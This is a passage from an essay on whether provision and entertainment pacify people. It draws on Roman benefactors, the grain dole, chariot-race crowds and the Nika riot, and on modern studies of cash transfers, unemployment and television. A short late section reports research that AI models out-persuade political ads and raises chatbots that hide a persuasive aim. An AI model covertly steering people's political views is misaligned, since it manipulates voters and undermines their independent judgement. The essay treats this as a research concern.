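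Zuiderhoek explains why the honours mattered using a theory of legitimacy from the political scientist David Beetham. Beetham argues that power is legitimate when it follows established rules, when rulers and ruled share the beliefs that justify those rules, and when the ruled show their consent. Roman law supplied the rules, and the old Greek belief that a good man spends his wealth on his city supplied the justification. The people showed their consent by honouring donors. Many elite families died out, so newcomers constantly had to prove that they belonged. Each round of gifts and honours helped them do this and also endorsed the system as a whole.

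This is a mild form of pacification. Rome and the councils had already taken much of the people's power, and gifts made the loss easier to accept. Zuiderhoek adds that townspeople accepted it more easily because the rich lived mainly off tenants and slaves in the countryside, while townspeople met them as customers, magistrates and benefactors. The tenants and slaves, who bore most of the system's burden, had little part in the exchange of gifts for acceptance.

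Christina Kuhn, in a review of *The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire*, accepted much of this but criticised its sweeping generalisations and shortage of concrete examples. The evidence for consent is a particular problem, because cities put up inscriptions to honour donors and these mostly record gratitude. A citizen who applauded a new bath-house may still have thought the councillors were thieves. In Prusa, the assembly became furious about financial corruption among the elite, which we know only because Dio Chrysostom's speeches survive.

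Historians also disagree about how much power the people had left to lose. Most have seen the popular assemblies of the Roman period as little more than a formality. Zuiderhoek thinks they remained active, pointing out that the people of Smyrna still elected the city's treasurers under Hadrian. Much of his other evidence concerns votes on gifts and honours, which he treats as a guide to politics in general. This may overstate the assemblies' power, since an oligarchy could easily let people debate the terms of a festival while it kept control of taxes and appointments.

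Domingo Gygax puts more weight on reciprocity, describing euergetism as a gift exchange in which the city gave the donor honours in return. He traces its elements back to well before the Hellenistic period. Democratic Athens was slow to combine them because Athenians associated large private generosity with tyrants and oligarchs. For a long time they preferred to assign public expenses to the rich as a duty, and they gave citizens few formal honours. From the 340s BC, with its empire long gone and the system of assigned expenses failing, the city began using honorific decrees to invite rich men to give.

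A review of *Benefactors and the Polis* objects that anthropologists have largely abandoned the gift theory behind this approach, and that *euergesia* meant a good deed of any kind. For example, the city of Tlos honoured a woman named Lalla as "mother of the polis" partly because she managed the money she had donated, lending it at interest so that the city did not have to. The point about reciprocity holds even without the theory, because donors plainly wanted something only the citizens could give.

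The power to grant or refuse honours gave the people some leverage. Plutarch, a Greek writer of about AD 100, warned politicians against buying popularity with lavish spending, because it encouraged the masses to think "they have the power to give and take away something important". The people of Ephesus once refused to honour a benefactor. But the threat of refusal worked only on someone who wanted the honours, and an owner who cared more about the opinion of other owners could have ignored it. Nor could it give citizens back the offices they had lost.

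### Spurius Maelius

Romans told a story about Spurius Maelius, a rich plebeian who held no office. During a famine, supposedly in 439 BC, he bought up grain and sold it cheaply to the people. Lucius Minucius, the official in charge of the grain supply, accused him of storing weapons in his house and holding secret meetings to make himself king. The Romans appointed the elderly Cincinnatus as dictator, and he summoned Maelius to answer the charge. Maelius refused to come, and Cincinnatus's deputy, Gaius Servilius Ahala, killed him. The authorities then demolished Maelius's house and distributed his grain to the people.

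Perhaps little of this happened. Livy, who gives the best-known version, wrote about four hundred years later, and Zuiderhoek counts the story among the "pious tales" that later Romans told. The story conveniently explained the name of the Aequimaelium, an open space in Rome where Maelius's house had supposedly stood. Minucius's post also looks suspiciously like the grain prefecture that Augustus created. Later writers may well have added details from the grain disputes of their own time to an old legend.

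The story is better evidence for what Romans of the late Republic feared. Cicero called Ahala's killing of Maelius glorious. The danger in the story is that the people would owe their cheap grain to Maelius, since nobody minds them receiving it after he is dead. Senators had the same worry about entertainment, and for a long time they stopped anyone from building a permanent stone theatre in Rome in case it made the donor too popular.

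Zuiderhoek suspects that the elites of Greek cities felt much the same, and that they rarely gave food away partly because feeding the whole city could make one man dangerously popular. It was safer to contribute to the city's grain fund, sell cheaply in a shortage, or hand out money by rank. Roman officials were wary too. When Pliny the Younger governed Bithynia, he told the emperor Trajan that he thought it corrupt for rich men to give money to a thousand or more people at a time, and Trajan agreed.

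In each case the resistance came from other powerful people, who did not want a rival to win popular support. Competition among the rich therefore limited how much power any one of them could gain by giving. It did little for the people's own power, because the usual solution was for the elite as a group, or in Rome the emperor, to manage provision.

### Gifts and entitlements

A gift and a legal entitlement can provide the same grain, but they differ in who can stop the supply and what the recipient owes. The benefactor of Sebastopolis could have sold his grain elsewhere the following year, and the townspeople could only have protested. Under Gracchus's law, a citizen in Rome could buy his ration whether or not any rich man felt generous. Ending that right took a change in the law or a dictator like Sulla.

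People who accepted a gift were also expected to give the donor praise and honours such as statues in return, publicly acknowledging that he deserved his position. A citizen who bought grain under Gracchus's law had no such obligation. He might well feel grateful to Gracchus and vote for him, but he could still buy the grain if he voted for someone else.

Many arrangements fell in between. In the second century AD, Attalos Adrastos gave Aphrodisias more than 120,000 denarii and forbade anyone to divert the money, whether by a decree of the assembly or by "violence of the mob". An endowment like this could keep paying after the donor had died or lost interest, so it gave people some of the security of an entitlement. But the donor still decided what the money was for, and he tried to prevent the citizens from ever changing its purpose.

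Romans were legally entitled to the dole under the emperors, but when Augustus considered abolishing it, no assembly could have stopped him. An entitlement protects people from a donor's change of mind, but to be protected from repeal they also need some power over whoever can change the law. A legal right to a share of AI profits would be safer than philanthropy from the owners of AI companies only while the recipients, or somebody they could rely on, could block its repeal.

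## The games as entertainment and as a place to protest

Emperors who fed the people of Rome also entertained them. Most of the games were part of state religious festivals. On an ordinary festival day, people watched actors and dancers in a theatre. Chariot races, which cost much more to stage, were often held on the last day. Gladiators generally fought in separate shows outside the regular calendar. Juvenal's word *circenses* refers to the races in the Circus Maximus, which Devereaux thinks were the most popular entertainment.

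### Days, seats and money

Rome had 57 days of regular games a year in the 80s BC, 77 under Augustus, and 177 by AD 354, after emperors had added festivals to mark their own occasions. The games took up less of most Romans' time than these totals suggest, because most people could not have found a seat on most of these days. For comparison, a British office worker today has more than 130 days off a year.

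Dionysius of Halicarnassus, who lived in Rome under Augustus, wrote that the Circus Maximus held 150,000 people, and about eighty years later Pliny the Elder put the figure at 250,000. A fourth-century list gives 385,000 "places", which some scholars read as feet of seating, enough for about 200,000 spectators. Platner (1929), in *Circus Maximus*, found that reading reasonable but thought nobody could be certain. McElduff (2020), in *The Circus Maximus*, accepts Pliny's figure and adds 250,000 people watching from the surrounding hills, which seems too high. In a city of about a million, the Circus would have seated between one resident in seven and one in four. The Colosseum, which opened in AD 80, held about 50,000 on the usual modern estimate, or one resident in twenty.

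The three theatres were far smaller, together seating fewer than 28,000 people, yet 56 of the 77 days under Augustus were theatre days and only 17 were race days. If every seat was always full, the regular games offered about 4.1 million places a year, or four visits for each resident. The same calculation for AD 354 gives about sixteen visits each, or more if the population had fallen by then, as it probably had. Keen fans went more often than the average, and many people hardly went at all. The games offered too few places to fill people's time, so if they kept people out of politics, they must have done it some other way.

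Under the Republic, magistrates staged the games with a grant from the treasury and added their own money, because a good show helped them win higher office. In *Pro Murena*, Cicero defended a man who had just won the consulship, and told the jury not to underrate how much the man's magnificent games had helped him. Emperors had less use for magistrates who used games to win popularity. Cassius Dio reports that Augustus, short of money for his wars and the night watch, stopped the treasury payments to praetors who put on gladiatorial shows. According to *Emperors and the Games*, Tiberius made further cuts.

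Emperors gradually took over the sponsorship of shows in the capital. Main (2013) explains in *Mob Politics* that by the fourth century a private citizen might still pay for an event, but only the emperor could receive the people's thanks. This dealt with the old fear that a rich man might win a following through his gifts. It also meant that a dissatisfied crowd knew to direct its complaints at the emperor.

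### Fronto and Cicero on the crowd

The clearest ancient statement that shows helped to control the people comes from Marcus Cornelius Fronto, a senator who taught rhetoric to the future emperor Marcus Aurelius. The passage appears in *The Emperor and the Plebs*, MIT OpenCourseWare's collection of texts for students. Fronto praises the emperor Trajan for paying attention even to actors and charioteers, because Trajan knew that the Roman people are "held fast by two things above all, the grain supply and the shows". Fronto writes that neglecting serious business does more harm, but neglecting amusements makes a ruler more unpopular. He adds that gifts of money satisfy only the people on the grain list, one by one, while shows please everybody.

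Fronto agrees with Juvenal about what the people wanted, but he approves of giving it to them because it makes the emperor popular. He does not claim that races distract people from concerns such as taxes. Cassiodorus, who wrote official letters for the Gothic king of Italy in the early sixth century, comes closer to that idea. In one letter, which McElduff reprints, the king agrees to pay for the races, although he thinks them foolish, because most people crave excitement and "oblivion of their cares". Both texts support the view that rulers intended the games to pacify people, though the king says he is compelled to humour the majority.

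In *Pro Sestio*, Cicero says that the Roman people show their judgement on public affairs most clearly at public meetings, at voting assemblies, and at plays and gladiatorial shows. He suggests that reactions at the shows could be more genuine than those at meetings or assemblies. Politicians packed meetings with hired supporters, and he claims that some laws passed with scarcely five men voting in each tribe. People hired applause at shows too, but he thought everyone could tell where it started.

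Cicero's main example is from 57 BC, when news reached the theatre that the Senate had backed his recall from exile. The audience applauded the senators as they came in. When his enemy Clodius arrived, people cursed and threatened him, and the actors turned towards him and chanted a line about the end of his vicious life. If Cicero is right about the mood, free grain had not made the audience friendly to Clodius.

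Cicero was not a neutral witness to his own popularity, and theatre audiences were not a fair sample of Romans. Senators and other rich men had the best seats. Edmondson, in *Public Spectacles*, retells Tacitus's story of two Frisian leaders who visited the Theatre of Pompey in AD 58 and were fascinated to see the audience seated by rank. The loudest approval for a senator may well have come from the rich men nearest the stage. But Cicero expected the jurors to accept that a theatre crowd's opinion mattered. He assumed the same in 44 BC, a few months after Caesar's murder, when he asked Mark Antony in the *Philippics* how he could ignore the shouting at the gladiatorial games.

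In Cicero's time, Rome still had all three occasions. After Tiberius moved the elections to the Senate in AD 14, only the shows, of the three, still regularly brought the people together in large numbers in front of those who governed them.

### Petitions to the emperor

People expected the emperor to attend the games and pay attention. In a passage McElduff quotes, Suetonius writes that the public had criticised Julius Caesar for reading letters and petitions during the races. Remembering this, Augustus did nothing but watch when he attended, and when he had to miss a show he sent his apologies and appointed someone to preside in his place.

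Crowds at the games also expected the emperor to listen. Josephus says in *Antiquities of the Jews*, a history from the late first century AD, that Romans petitioned their emperors in great numbers at the races, and that emperors usually granted the requests readily. He probably meant small favours. Emperors were less certain to grant expensive requests. In AD 32 people spent several days in the theatre demanding cheaper grain, more outspokenly than people usually dared to speak to an emperor. Tiberius scolded the Senate and the magistrates for failing to restrain them. But he evidently thought he owed the public an explanation, because he also defended his record, listing the provinces that supplied the grain and pointing out that he imported far more than Augustus had.

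Early in AD 41, a crowd at the races begged Caligula to reduce their taxes. He refused, and when the shouting grew louder he sent soldiers to seize those shouting and kill them on the spot. Josephus says that a great many died, and that the others fell silent because they saw that they could be killed for asking.

The killings did have a political effect, though not one the crowd could have planned. Chaerea, an officer of the guard who could get close to Caligula while armed, was already plotting against him. Caligula mocked Chaerea as effeminate and had made him collect overdue taxes. Josephus writes that the massacre strengthened Chaerea's resolve, and he killed the emperor soon afterwards.

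The story may not be reliable in detail. Benjamin Kelly (2007), in *Riot Control and Imperial Ideology in the Roman Empire*, collected accounts of emperors who sent soldiers to massacre crowds that had only shouted. All of them concern rulers whom the writer or later tradition disliked, including Caligula, Nero, Domitian and Commodus. In accounts of respected emperors using troops, the crowd has usually turned violent first. Bad emperors may have behaved worse, but writers may also have invented massacres by emperors they hated, or left out those by emperors they admired.

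Kelly therefore treats the stories mainly as evidence that upper-class Romans thought an emperor should respond to disorder, preferably by persuading people in person, and should put up with insults. In one anecdote, the emperor Constantine asks his two brothers what to do about a rude crowd in Rome. One recommends massacring the crowd, the other recommends ignoring it, and Constantine ignores it. Whether or not this happened, these expectations gave people at the games some protection. An emperor who violated them risked looking like a tyrant to the officers and senators around him, who were best placed to kill him.

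That tolerance had limits. At Pollentia, a town in northern Italy, people refused to release the body of a senior centurion until his heirs paid for a gladiatorial show. Tiberius sent in two cohorts of soldiers, then imprisoned the town's councillors and most of its people for life. After a deadly riot in the amphitheatre at Pompeii in AD 59, the authorities exiled the ringleaders and banned similar gatherings there for ten years. Neither crowd was protesting against the government. But the people of Pollentia used force to get more entertainment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that games made people docile.

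Soldiers could not always keep order at the shows. In AD 15 some of the soldiers on duty at a theatre in Rome died in a riot, and more theatre riots followed in Tiberius's reign. Kelly notes that in ancient accounts troops usually win quickly in open squares but have more trouble in theatres and narrow streets. Ancient writers may have exaggerated this difficulty too, but it would help explain why emperors with thousands of guards in the city still preferred to talk.

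### The Nika riot

The largest protest to grow out of the games took place in Constantinople, the eastern capital, in January 532. By then, organisations called circus factions provided the horses, charioteers and performers, largely with public money. The main factions, the Blues and the Greens, each had their own block of seats and trained supporters who led the chanting. Justinian had favoured the Blues before he became emperor, but afterwards he ordered officials to punish both factions equally.

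In *History of the Later Roman Empire*, J. B. Bury (1923) reconstructed the Nika riot day by day. The city prefect had condemned seven men for murder after an earlier riot. The hangman bungled two of the executions, and monks rescued the survivors, a Blue and a Green, and took them to a church. Three days later, at the races in the Hippodrome, both factions begged Justinian to pardon the two men. He did not answer. At the twenty-second race the crowd shouted, "Long live the humane Greens and Blues!" The old rivals had joined forces and took *nika*, "conquer", as their watchword. That evening they broke open the prison and set fires that destroyed the Senate house and the church of St Sophia.

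Justinian ordered more races for the next day, presumably hoping to calm people down. Instead the factions burned part of the Hippodrome and made a bigger demand, the dismissal of three unpopular officials. These were the city prefect Eudaemon, the chief legal minister Tribonian, and John of Cappadocia, who ran the empire's finances. Justinian replaced all three.

Bury thought this would normally have ended the trouble. But the city was full of country people whom John's taxes had ruined, and some senators wanted a new emperor. The palace guards refused to fight for either side. On the Sunday, Justinian came to the Hippodrome with a copy of the Gospels and swore to grant an amnesty and meet the people's demands. Many in the crowd shouted that he was lying. They then found Hypatius, a nephew of the former emperor Anastasius, and crowned him with a gold chain against his will.

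Justinian considered escaping by sea, until his wife Theodora persuaded him to stay. He sent a court official, Narses, to bribe the Blues and remind them of past favours. Two generals then led soldiers into the packed Hippodrome from different sides and attacked. Procopius, in *Justinian Suppresses the Nika Revolt, 532*, puts the dead at more than 30,000. Bury estimated that Justinian had at most 1,500 soldiers he could rely on, so each would have had to kill about twenty people. Many victims may have died in the crush, but Procopius's figure could also be much too high. Justinian executed Hypatius, banished eighteen senators and confiscated their property. He later gave Tribonian and John their old posts back.

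For about five days the crowd had more power than any Roman voter had had for centuries, and it came close to replacing the emperor. But the outcome depended heavily on people outside the crowd, including the senators who pressed for a new emperor and the guards who stood aside. After Justinian divided the factions and found soldiers willing to fight, those soldiers trapped the crowd in the Hippodrome.

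### Political theatre or sports crowd

Modern historians have mostly taken the political side of the games seriously. Zvi Yavetz, in *Plebs and Princeps* (1969), pointed out that emperors worked hard to stay popular with the city's people, although they had troops who could put down a riot. Keith Hopkins, in *Death and Renewal* (1983), called the gladiatorial shows political theatre. The emperor displayed his power and generosity, and citizens who no longer voted could still confront him face to face, protected by their numbers. This fits the evidence well for the first two centuries AD, but it leaves open how often people came to confront the emperor, since most presumably came to see the show.

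Alan Cameron took that doubt furthest in *Circus Factions* (1976). Earlier scholars had described the Blues and Greens as something like political parties, divided by religion, neighbourhood or social class. Cameron showed that the evidence for this was very weak, and compared most of the violence to football hooliganism. Procopius had described the rivalry in similar terms at the time, calling it "a disease of the soul" that set even brothers against each other.

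More recent historians, including Wolf Liebeschuetz and Peter Bell, accept much of this but think Cameron went too far. Main, who takes their side, argues that the factions did not need a programme to matter politically. They were the best-organised group in a place where the public could address the emperor, and an ordinary petitioner did much better when they chanted in his support. Main also points out that our accounts come from upper-class writers, who had little interest in why rioters were angry.

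Emperors treated the factions as politically important. Antigone's *Chariot-Racing Hooliganism* (2021) recounts that Theodosius II rearranged the Hippodrome's seats to suit the Greens, and that his successor Marcian barred Greens from public office. Anastasius tried to stay neutral, then announced that he supported the Reds, a much less popular team. Main suggests that backing one major faction helped stop the two from combining, as they did against Justinian. Cameron seems right that the factions were groups of sports fans, but his critics also seem right that they could act politically, since even fans with no political aims already had leaders, chants and a meeting place if they later wanted to demand something.

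In *The Lure of the Arena* (2011), Garrett Fagan used modern social psychology to explain why people enjoyed watching others fight and die. He attributed much of the appeal to the pleasure of belonging to a crowd that shared strong feelings and looked down on the victims. This suggests that the games could serve both protest and control. Cheering together could give people the confidence to challenge an emperor, but it could also make them more comfortable with a social order that ranked them above the slaves and criminals in the arena, though below the senators.

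### What a crowd could win

Crowds were best at removing unpopular officials. A chariot-race protest led to Cleander's death in AD 190, and the factions later forced out officials repeatedly. In about 494, the Greens of Antioch attacked a newly appointed governor named Calliopius, and Anastasius immediately replaced him. Main explains that protesters went after officials instead of policies because there was no public debate in which they could argue for a different tax. They could still name the man who collected it, and an emperor could dismiss him without admitting a mistake of his own.

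The factions occasionally influenced appointments too. In 498, after the Greens had rioted and burned parts of Constantinople, Anastasius punished many of them but made one of their patrons, Plato, prefect of the city. This is about as close as the factions came to choosing an official while the emperor remained in control. The emperor still made the appointment and could reverse it, as Justinian later reversed the dismissals he had granted during the Nika riot.

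Changing a law was harder. Under Nero, the Senate voted to execute all the household slaves of a murdered official, in line with ancient custom. A crowd with stones and firebrands delayed the executions, but Nero rebuked the people by edict and lined the road with soldiers while guards led the slaves to their deaths. This crowd protested in the streets, but crowds at the races also had no power to propose laws or vote them down.

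The crowd's advantage was that everyone was in the same place. A person who resented a tax could hear thousands of others complaining about it, and the emperor had to respond or refuse to in front of them. Rulers could not easily take this away, because people also rioted when an emperor cancelled the races, as they did in 514 and 550. Much of the crowd's leverage came from having to go out to see the show. Entertainment at home, from television to whatever AI may produce, does not bring an audience together in front of its ruler, so Rome offers little reassurance about it.

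## Whether income and entertainment make people less political

Ancient writers had strong opinions about how grain and chariot racing affected the Roman people, but none compared people who received grain with similar people who did not. Economists and political scientists have since made such comparisons for cash payments, unemployment and television. Their results are evidence about premise 5 of the argument, that comfort and entertainment make people less inclined to use or defend the leverage they still have.

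People who are given income and entertainment might take less part in politics, because they have less to complain about or more enjoyable things to do. Or they might become more loyal to whoever pays them, and keep voting but less independently. Most researchers have measured turnout, because officials record who voted. Fewer have measured loyalty, and these studies rarely cover strikes or protests.

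### Cash and turnout

The research group OpenResearch organised a randomised trial in which non-profits gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, used surveys and official turnout records to compare the groups. They found no effect on voting or other political activity. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect as large as this gap would predict. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either.

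Some participants had withdrawn from politics, but the money does not seem to have caused this. People in both groups gave similar reasons for staying away, mainly stress, disillusionment and the anger of public debate. In OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, one recipient says that "my personal peace is more important" than whatever is going on outside.

The trial could still have missed a small effect in either direction. It also left most people's working lives intact. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments reduced labour market participation by only 4.1 percentage points. Broockman and colleagues even found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

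Lottery prizes offer a test with larger sums. Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, used Norwegian registers to study people who had won more than 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000. The median prize was 250,000 kroner, roughly 60 per cent of the median yearly income. Winners were 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote if they had won in the two years before an election, and earlier wins made no clear difference. Turnout is normally 9 to 13 points higher among Norwegians who are that much further up the income scale, so most of the usual gap must have other causes. Geys and Sørensen could not identify people who had bought tickets and lost, so they used people who had won in earlier years in their place.

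Money may matter more to people who receive it while growing up. In the 1990s a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation in North Carolina, and the tribe began sharing part of the profits among all its adult members, whether or not they worked. Researchers were already following about 1,400 children in the area, roughly a quarter of them Native American. Families outside the tribe received no payments and served as the comparison group.

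Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, looked up both generations in voting records. The payments did not change how often parents voted. Among their children, who were teenagers when the payments started, those from poorer families grew up to vote more, while those from better-off families did not. The working paper, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (2018), estimates the increase at 8 to 20 percentage points for payments that averaged $4,700 a year. Akee and colleagues suspect that schooling contributed to the increase, because the payments made poorer children more likely to finish high school on time.

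These payments had no end date, so they are unusually relevant to lasting provision. But a casino also brings jobs and visitors, which may have affected Cherokee families differently from their neighbours. The tribe paid the money, but Akee and colleagues studied voting in US elections, so their results do not show whether members became more or less willing to challenge the tribe's own leaders.

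Alaska comes closer to paying everyone. Since 1982 the state has sent residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, about a month before election day. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, found that increasing the dividend by 10 per cent, or about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The young and the poor accounted for most of the increase, and survey answers suggested that the money made people less apathetic. However, the dividend varies mainly from year to year, so other things that affect voting may have changed in the same years and caused some of the increase.

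An older Alaskan scheme seems to have had the opposite effect. The Longevity Bonus paid $100 a month to people aged 65 or over who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Officials processed applications in batches, so some people who had applied before the November 1976 election received their first cheque before it and others just after. In a preliminary draft, *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, Mahdavi (2019) compared 448 registered voters from the two groups. Those who had already been paid were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote. The difference was 20 points among people whose first cheques came within about a month of the election, but that group had only 83 people.

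This is the only sizeable fall in participation among these cash studies, and it occurred among people mostly past working age who were living partly on oil money from the state. But everyone in the comparison was about to receive the same monthly income, so Mahdavi measured the effect of the first cheque arriving. Mahdavi suggests that recipients may have spent the money on a trip or some other pleasure instead of voting, which a person could do once and still vote in every later election.

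Most of the cash studies found that a higher income either didn't change voting or modestly increased it, so they give little support to the idea that it makes people stop voting. They also suggest that adults' political habits are hard to shift in either direction, which is less reassuring if those adults formed their habits in a society with jobs.

### Loyalty to whoever pays

Uruguay's PANES programme paid poor households a monthly sum for about two and a half years from 2005. Officials scored applicants on poverty and paid only households on one side of a cut-off. Families just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise similar, so Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito could compare them to estimate the effect of the money in *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011). Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the government that paid them to the previous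 one. The sample was 2,232 families, according to *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?*, a summary from IDP, a Brazilian university.

Manacorda and colleagues estimated the difference at 21 to 28 points in an earlier version from 2009, so its direction is more certain than its size. People also stated these preferences in a survey, and some may not have voted that way.

The US trial suggests that cash alone would not have had such an effect. Recipients became more favourable towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. They also felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch suggests this is probably because people in a better mood judge most things more kindly. Recipients' party loyalties and policy views otherwise changed little. In Uruguay, the government itself made the payments,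 so people could credit it for them.

Voters are supposed to reward policies they like, so supporting a government that has helped you is not a loss of power. Manacorda and colleagues think recipients used the payments to judge what their politicians were like. The extra support also continued after the programme ended, when recipients no longer had a payment to lose by criticising the government, so it looks more like gratitude or considered judgement than dependence.

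Still, if a government paid nearly everyone, a gain of 11 points would be enough to win most elections. Opposition parties could limit this advantage by promising the same payments, if voters believed them. The result gives some support to the part of Hadshar's scenario in which candidates compete on handouts, but voters in Uruguay could still choose between governments with different aims.

### Unemployment and apathy

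The best-known evidence that people without work lose interest in politics comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, 1933) describes the village during the winter of 1931–32, when most families had nobody in work. People had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main daily paper fell more steeply than subscriptions to a paper with lighter content.

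Marienthal was both idle and poor. Families lived on unemployment relief worth a fraction of a wage, and some had used up their entitlement to it. The researchers sorted families by their state of mind, which followed income fairly closely. Families they called "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult (counting children as fractions of an adult), while the "apathetic" had 19. On these figures, much of the apathy came from poverty, which people would not face in an AI economy that provided for them generously.

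But idleness probably did some harm of its own. Men drifted along the main street, stopping often, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Women in the same households were just as poor, but they still had cooking, cleaning and children to organise their time, and kept up a steadier pace. This comparison is suggestive at best, because men had also lost more status when the mill closed. The researchers also studied only Marienthal, and had no similar village with a working mill to compare it with.

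Unemployed people still vote much less than others. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, found that turnout in the Finnish districts they examined was 36 per cent among the unemployed and 63 per cent among people with jobs. Unemployed people also differ from others in schooling, health and much else, so losing a job may explain only part of the gap. But high unemployment can raise overall turnout. Burden and Wichowsky (2014), in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, found that turnout in the United States rose with unemployment. Those voters were presumably angry or worried about the economy, and people who were comfortably provided for would have less reason to be.

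Hirvonen and colleagues studied a basic income experiment that partly separates idleness from poverty. In January 2017 Finland chose 2,000 unemployed people at random and paid them €560 a month for two years. This was about the same as the ordinary unemployment benefit, but recipients kept it even if they found a job or did not look for one. For people who stayed out of work, the money hardly changed, but much of the supervision stopped.

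Turnout in the municipal elections that April was 2.9 points higher among recipients than among other unemployed people. Only 655 recipients lived where electronic voting records were available, so the difference amounts to about 19 extra voters and is narrowly within the range that chance could produce. The evidence is stronger for people whose age, education and other characteristics did not clearly predict whether they would vote. Their turnout rose by 6.5 points, and by 4.9 points in the national elections of 2019, after the payments had ended. By 2021 the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

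The increase seems to have come from people who remained unemployed. Among recipients out of work for more than nine months in 2017, turnout was 5.4 percentage points higher than among similar people on ordinary benefits, while recipients who worked most of the year showed no increase. Hirvonen and colleagues caution that the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. In a separate survey, recipients reported more trust in parliament and a stronger feeling that they could influence society. Only 28 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group answered, so those who did may have been unusually content or engaged.

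These results suggest that people without jobs can become more politically active when the state stops supervising them, even if it pays them no more. They count against the idea that an unconditional income makes idle people passive. They do not show that idleness is harmless, since both groups began the experiment out of work and recipients kept looking for jobs about as hard as the other group. The rise in trust could also be a mild form of loyalty to the payer. Higher trust in parliament and more frequent voting are both usually signs of a healthy democracy, but higher trust would also suit a government that wanted a grateful public.

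Many retired people vote regularly without doing paid work, which is another reason to doubt that idleness alone causes apathy. Current evidence suggests that poverty and humiliating treatment by officials explain a good part of the political withdrawal of the unemployed. It is still unclear how much of that withdrawal would remain if unemployment were comfortable and carried no stigma.

### Television

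Television is the closest well-documented modern equivalent of the games, and it seems to have reduced voting in the United States. Stations reached different parts of the country in different years, and Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used those differences to estimate that television accounted for 25 to 50 per cent of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. He notes that the fall was surprising because Americans were becoming richer and better educated while many legal barriers to registration were coming down.

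Gentzkow attributes the drop in voter turnout to television displacing political news, rather than simply to people being too entertained to care. When television arrived, people bought fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which carried more political coverage, and surveys showed that they knew less about politics. Turnout fell most in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered at length and television mostly ignored.

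The estimate holds only if nothing else lowered turnout in the places that got television early, and the cities that got it first differed from those that got it later. The effect also may not be permanent. In 2020, after seventy years of television and with far more entertainment available at home, turnout in the US presidential election was the highest in more than a century, apparently because many voters thought a great deal was at stake.

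### Entertainment under a dictatorship

West German television in East Germany is a more direct test of pacification, because East Germans had no free elections to vote in. Most of them could watch West German channels, but the signal did not reach some areas, particularly around Dresden. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used formerly classified surveys to compare people with and without reception. Viewers were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime, contrary to the conventional view among scholars of democratisation that foreign broadcasts weaken authoritarian governments.

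In *Media Effects*, a summary on his website, Hainmueller attributes this to people watching the channels mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. The programmes came from a rival state, but the regime still benefited from them.

Survey answers from a dictatorship are never fully reliable, but people in both areas had reason to hide their opinions, so caution alone would not explain why viewers were more positive. People around Dresden may also have had other grounds for discontent, which is harder to rule out. Kern and Hainmueller found some support in people's behaviour, because applications to leave the country also followed the pattern they would expect.

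Any comfort viewers drew from West German television did not save the regime in 1989. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes a later article in which Kern asked whether television news of the protests had spread the revolution. He concluded that it had not, because reception made no clear difference to how protest spread. If that is right, viewers' greater contentment did not keep them from protesting either. Entertainment seems to have made people happier with the regime in ordinary times, but that support did little to protect it once it was visibly failing and protesters were going unpunished.

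### Berlusconi's channels

Silvio Berlusconi, who later became Italy's prime minister, owned the television network Mediaset, which at first showed only entertainment. It spread across Italy in the early 1980s, reaching some places several years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places and individuals with early and late access. People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections.

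The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children scored lower on cognitive tests as adults and were less civic-minded. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist language.

Of these cases, this one best supports the worry about AI owners, because a private provider of entertainment gained political support by providing it. Berlusconi's channels had been on air for more than a decade before he ran for office, so viewers could hardly have been making a bargain. But some of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. Mediaset began broadcasting news before the 1994 election, and elderly people who were already loyal to its channels would have seen coverage that favoured its owner. Berlusconi's advantage also did not guarantee him victory. He lost the 1996 and 2006 elections because enough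 Italians still wanted someone else and had the votes to elect them.

### Persuasion and distraction by AI

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that the models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. But a message works only if people receive and accept it, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In many such trials, people have agreed to a political conversation. Participants in experiments on elections in three countries also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* People may respond differently to a chatbot that hides its purpose.

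Entertainment can distract people from politics without persuading them of anything. This distraction may even hinder persuasion, since someone who never discusses politics with a chatbot will not hear its political arguments. Gentzkow's results suggest that the number of hours people spend on AI companions and generated entertainment may matter less than whether these replace a source of political news. A companion that discusses the news could leave its user better informed than a television serial would, but whoever runs the companion would then have some control over what the user learned.

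### Permanent provision without jobs

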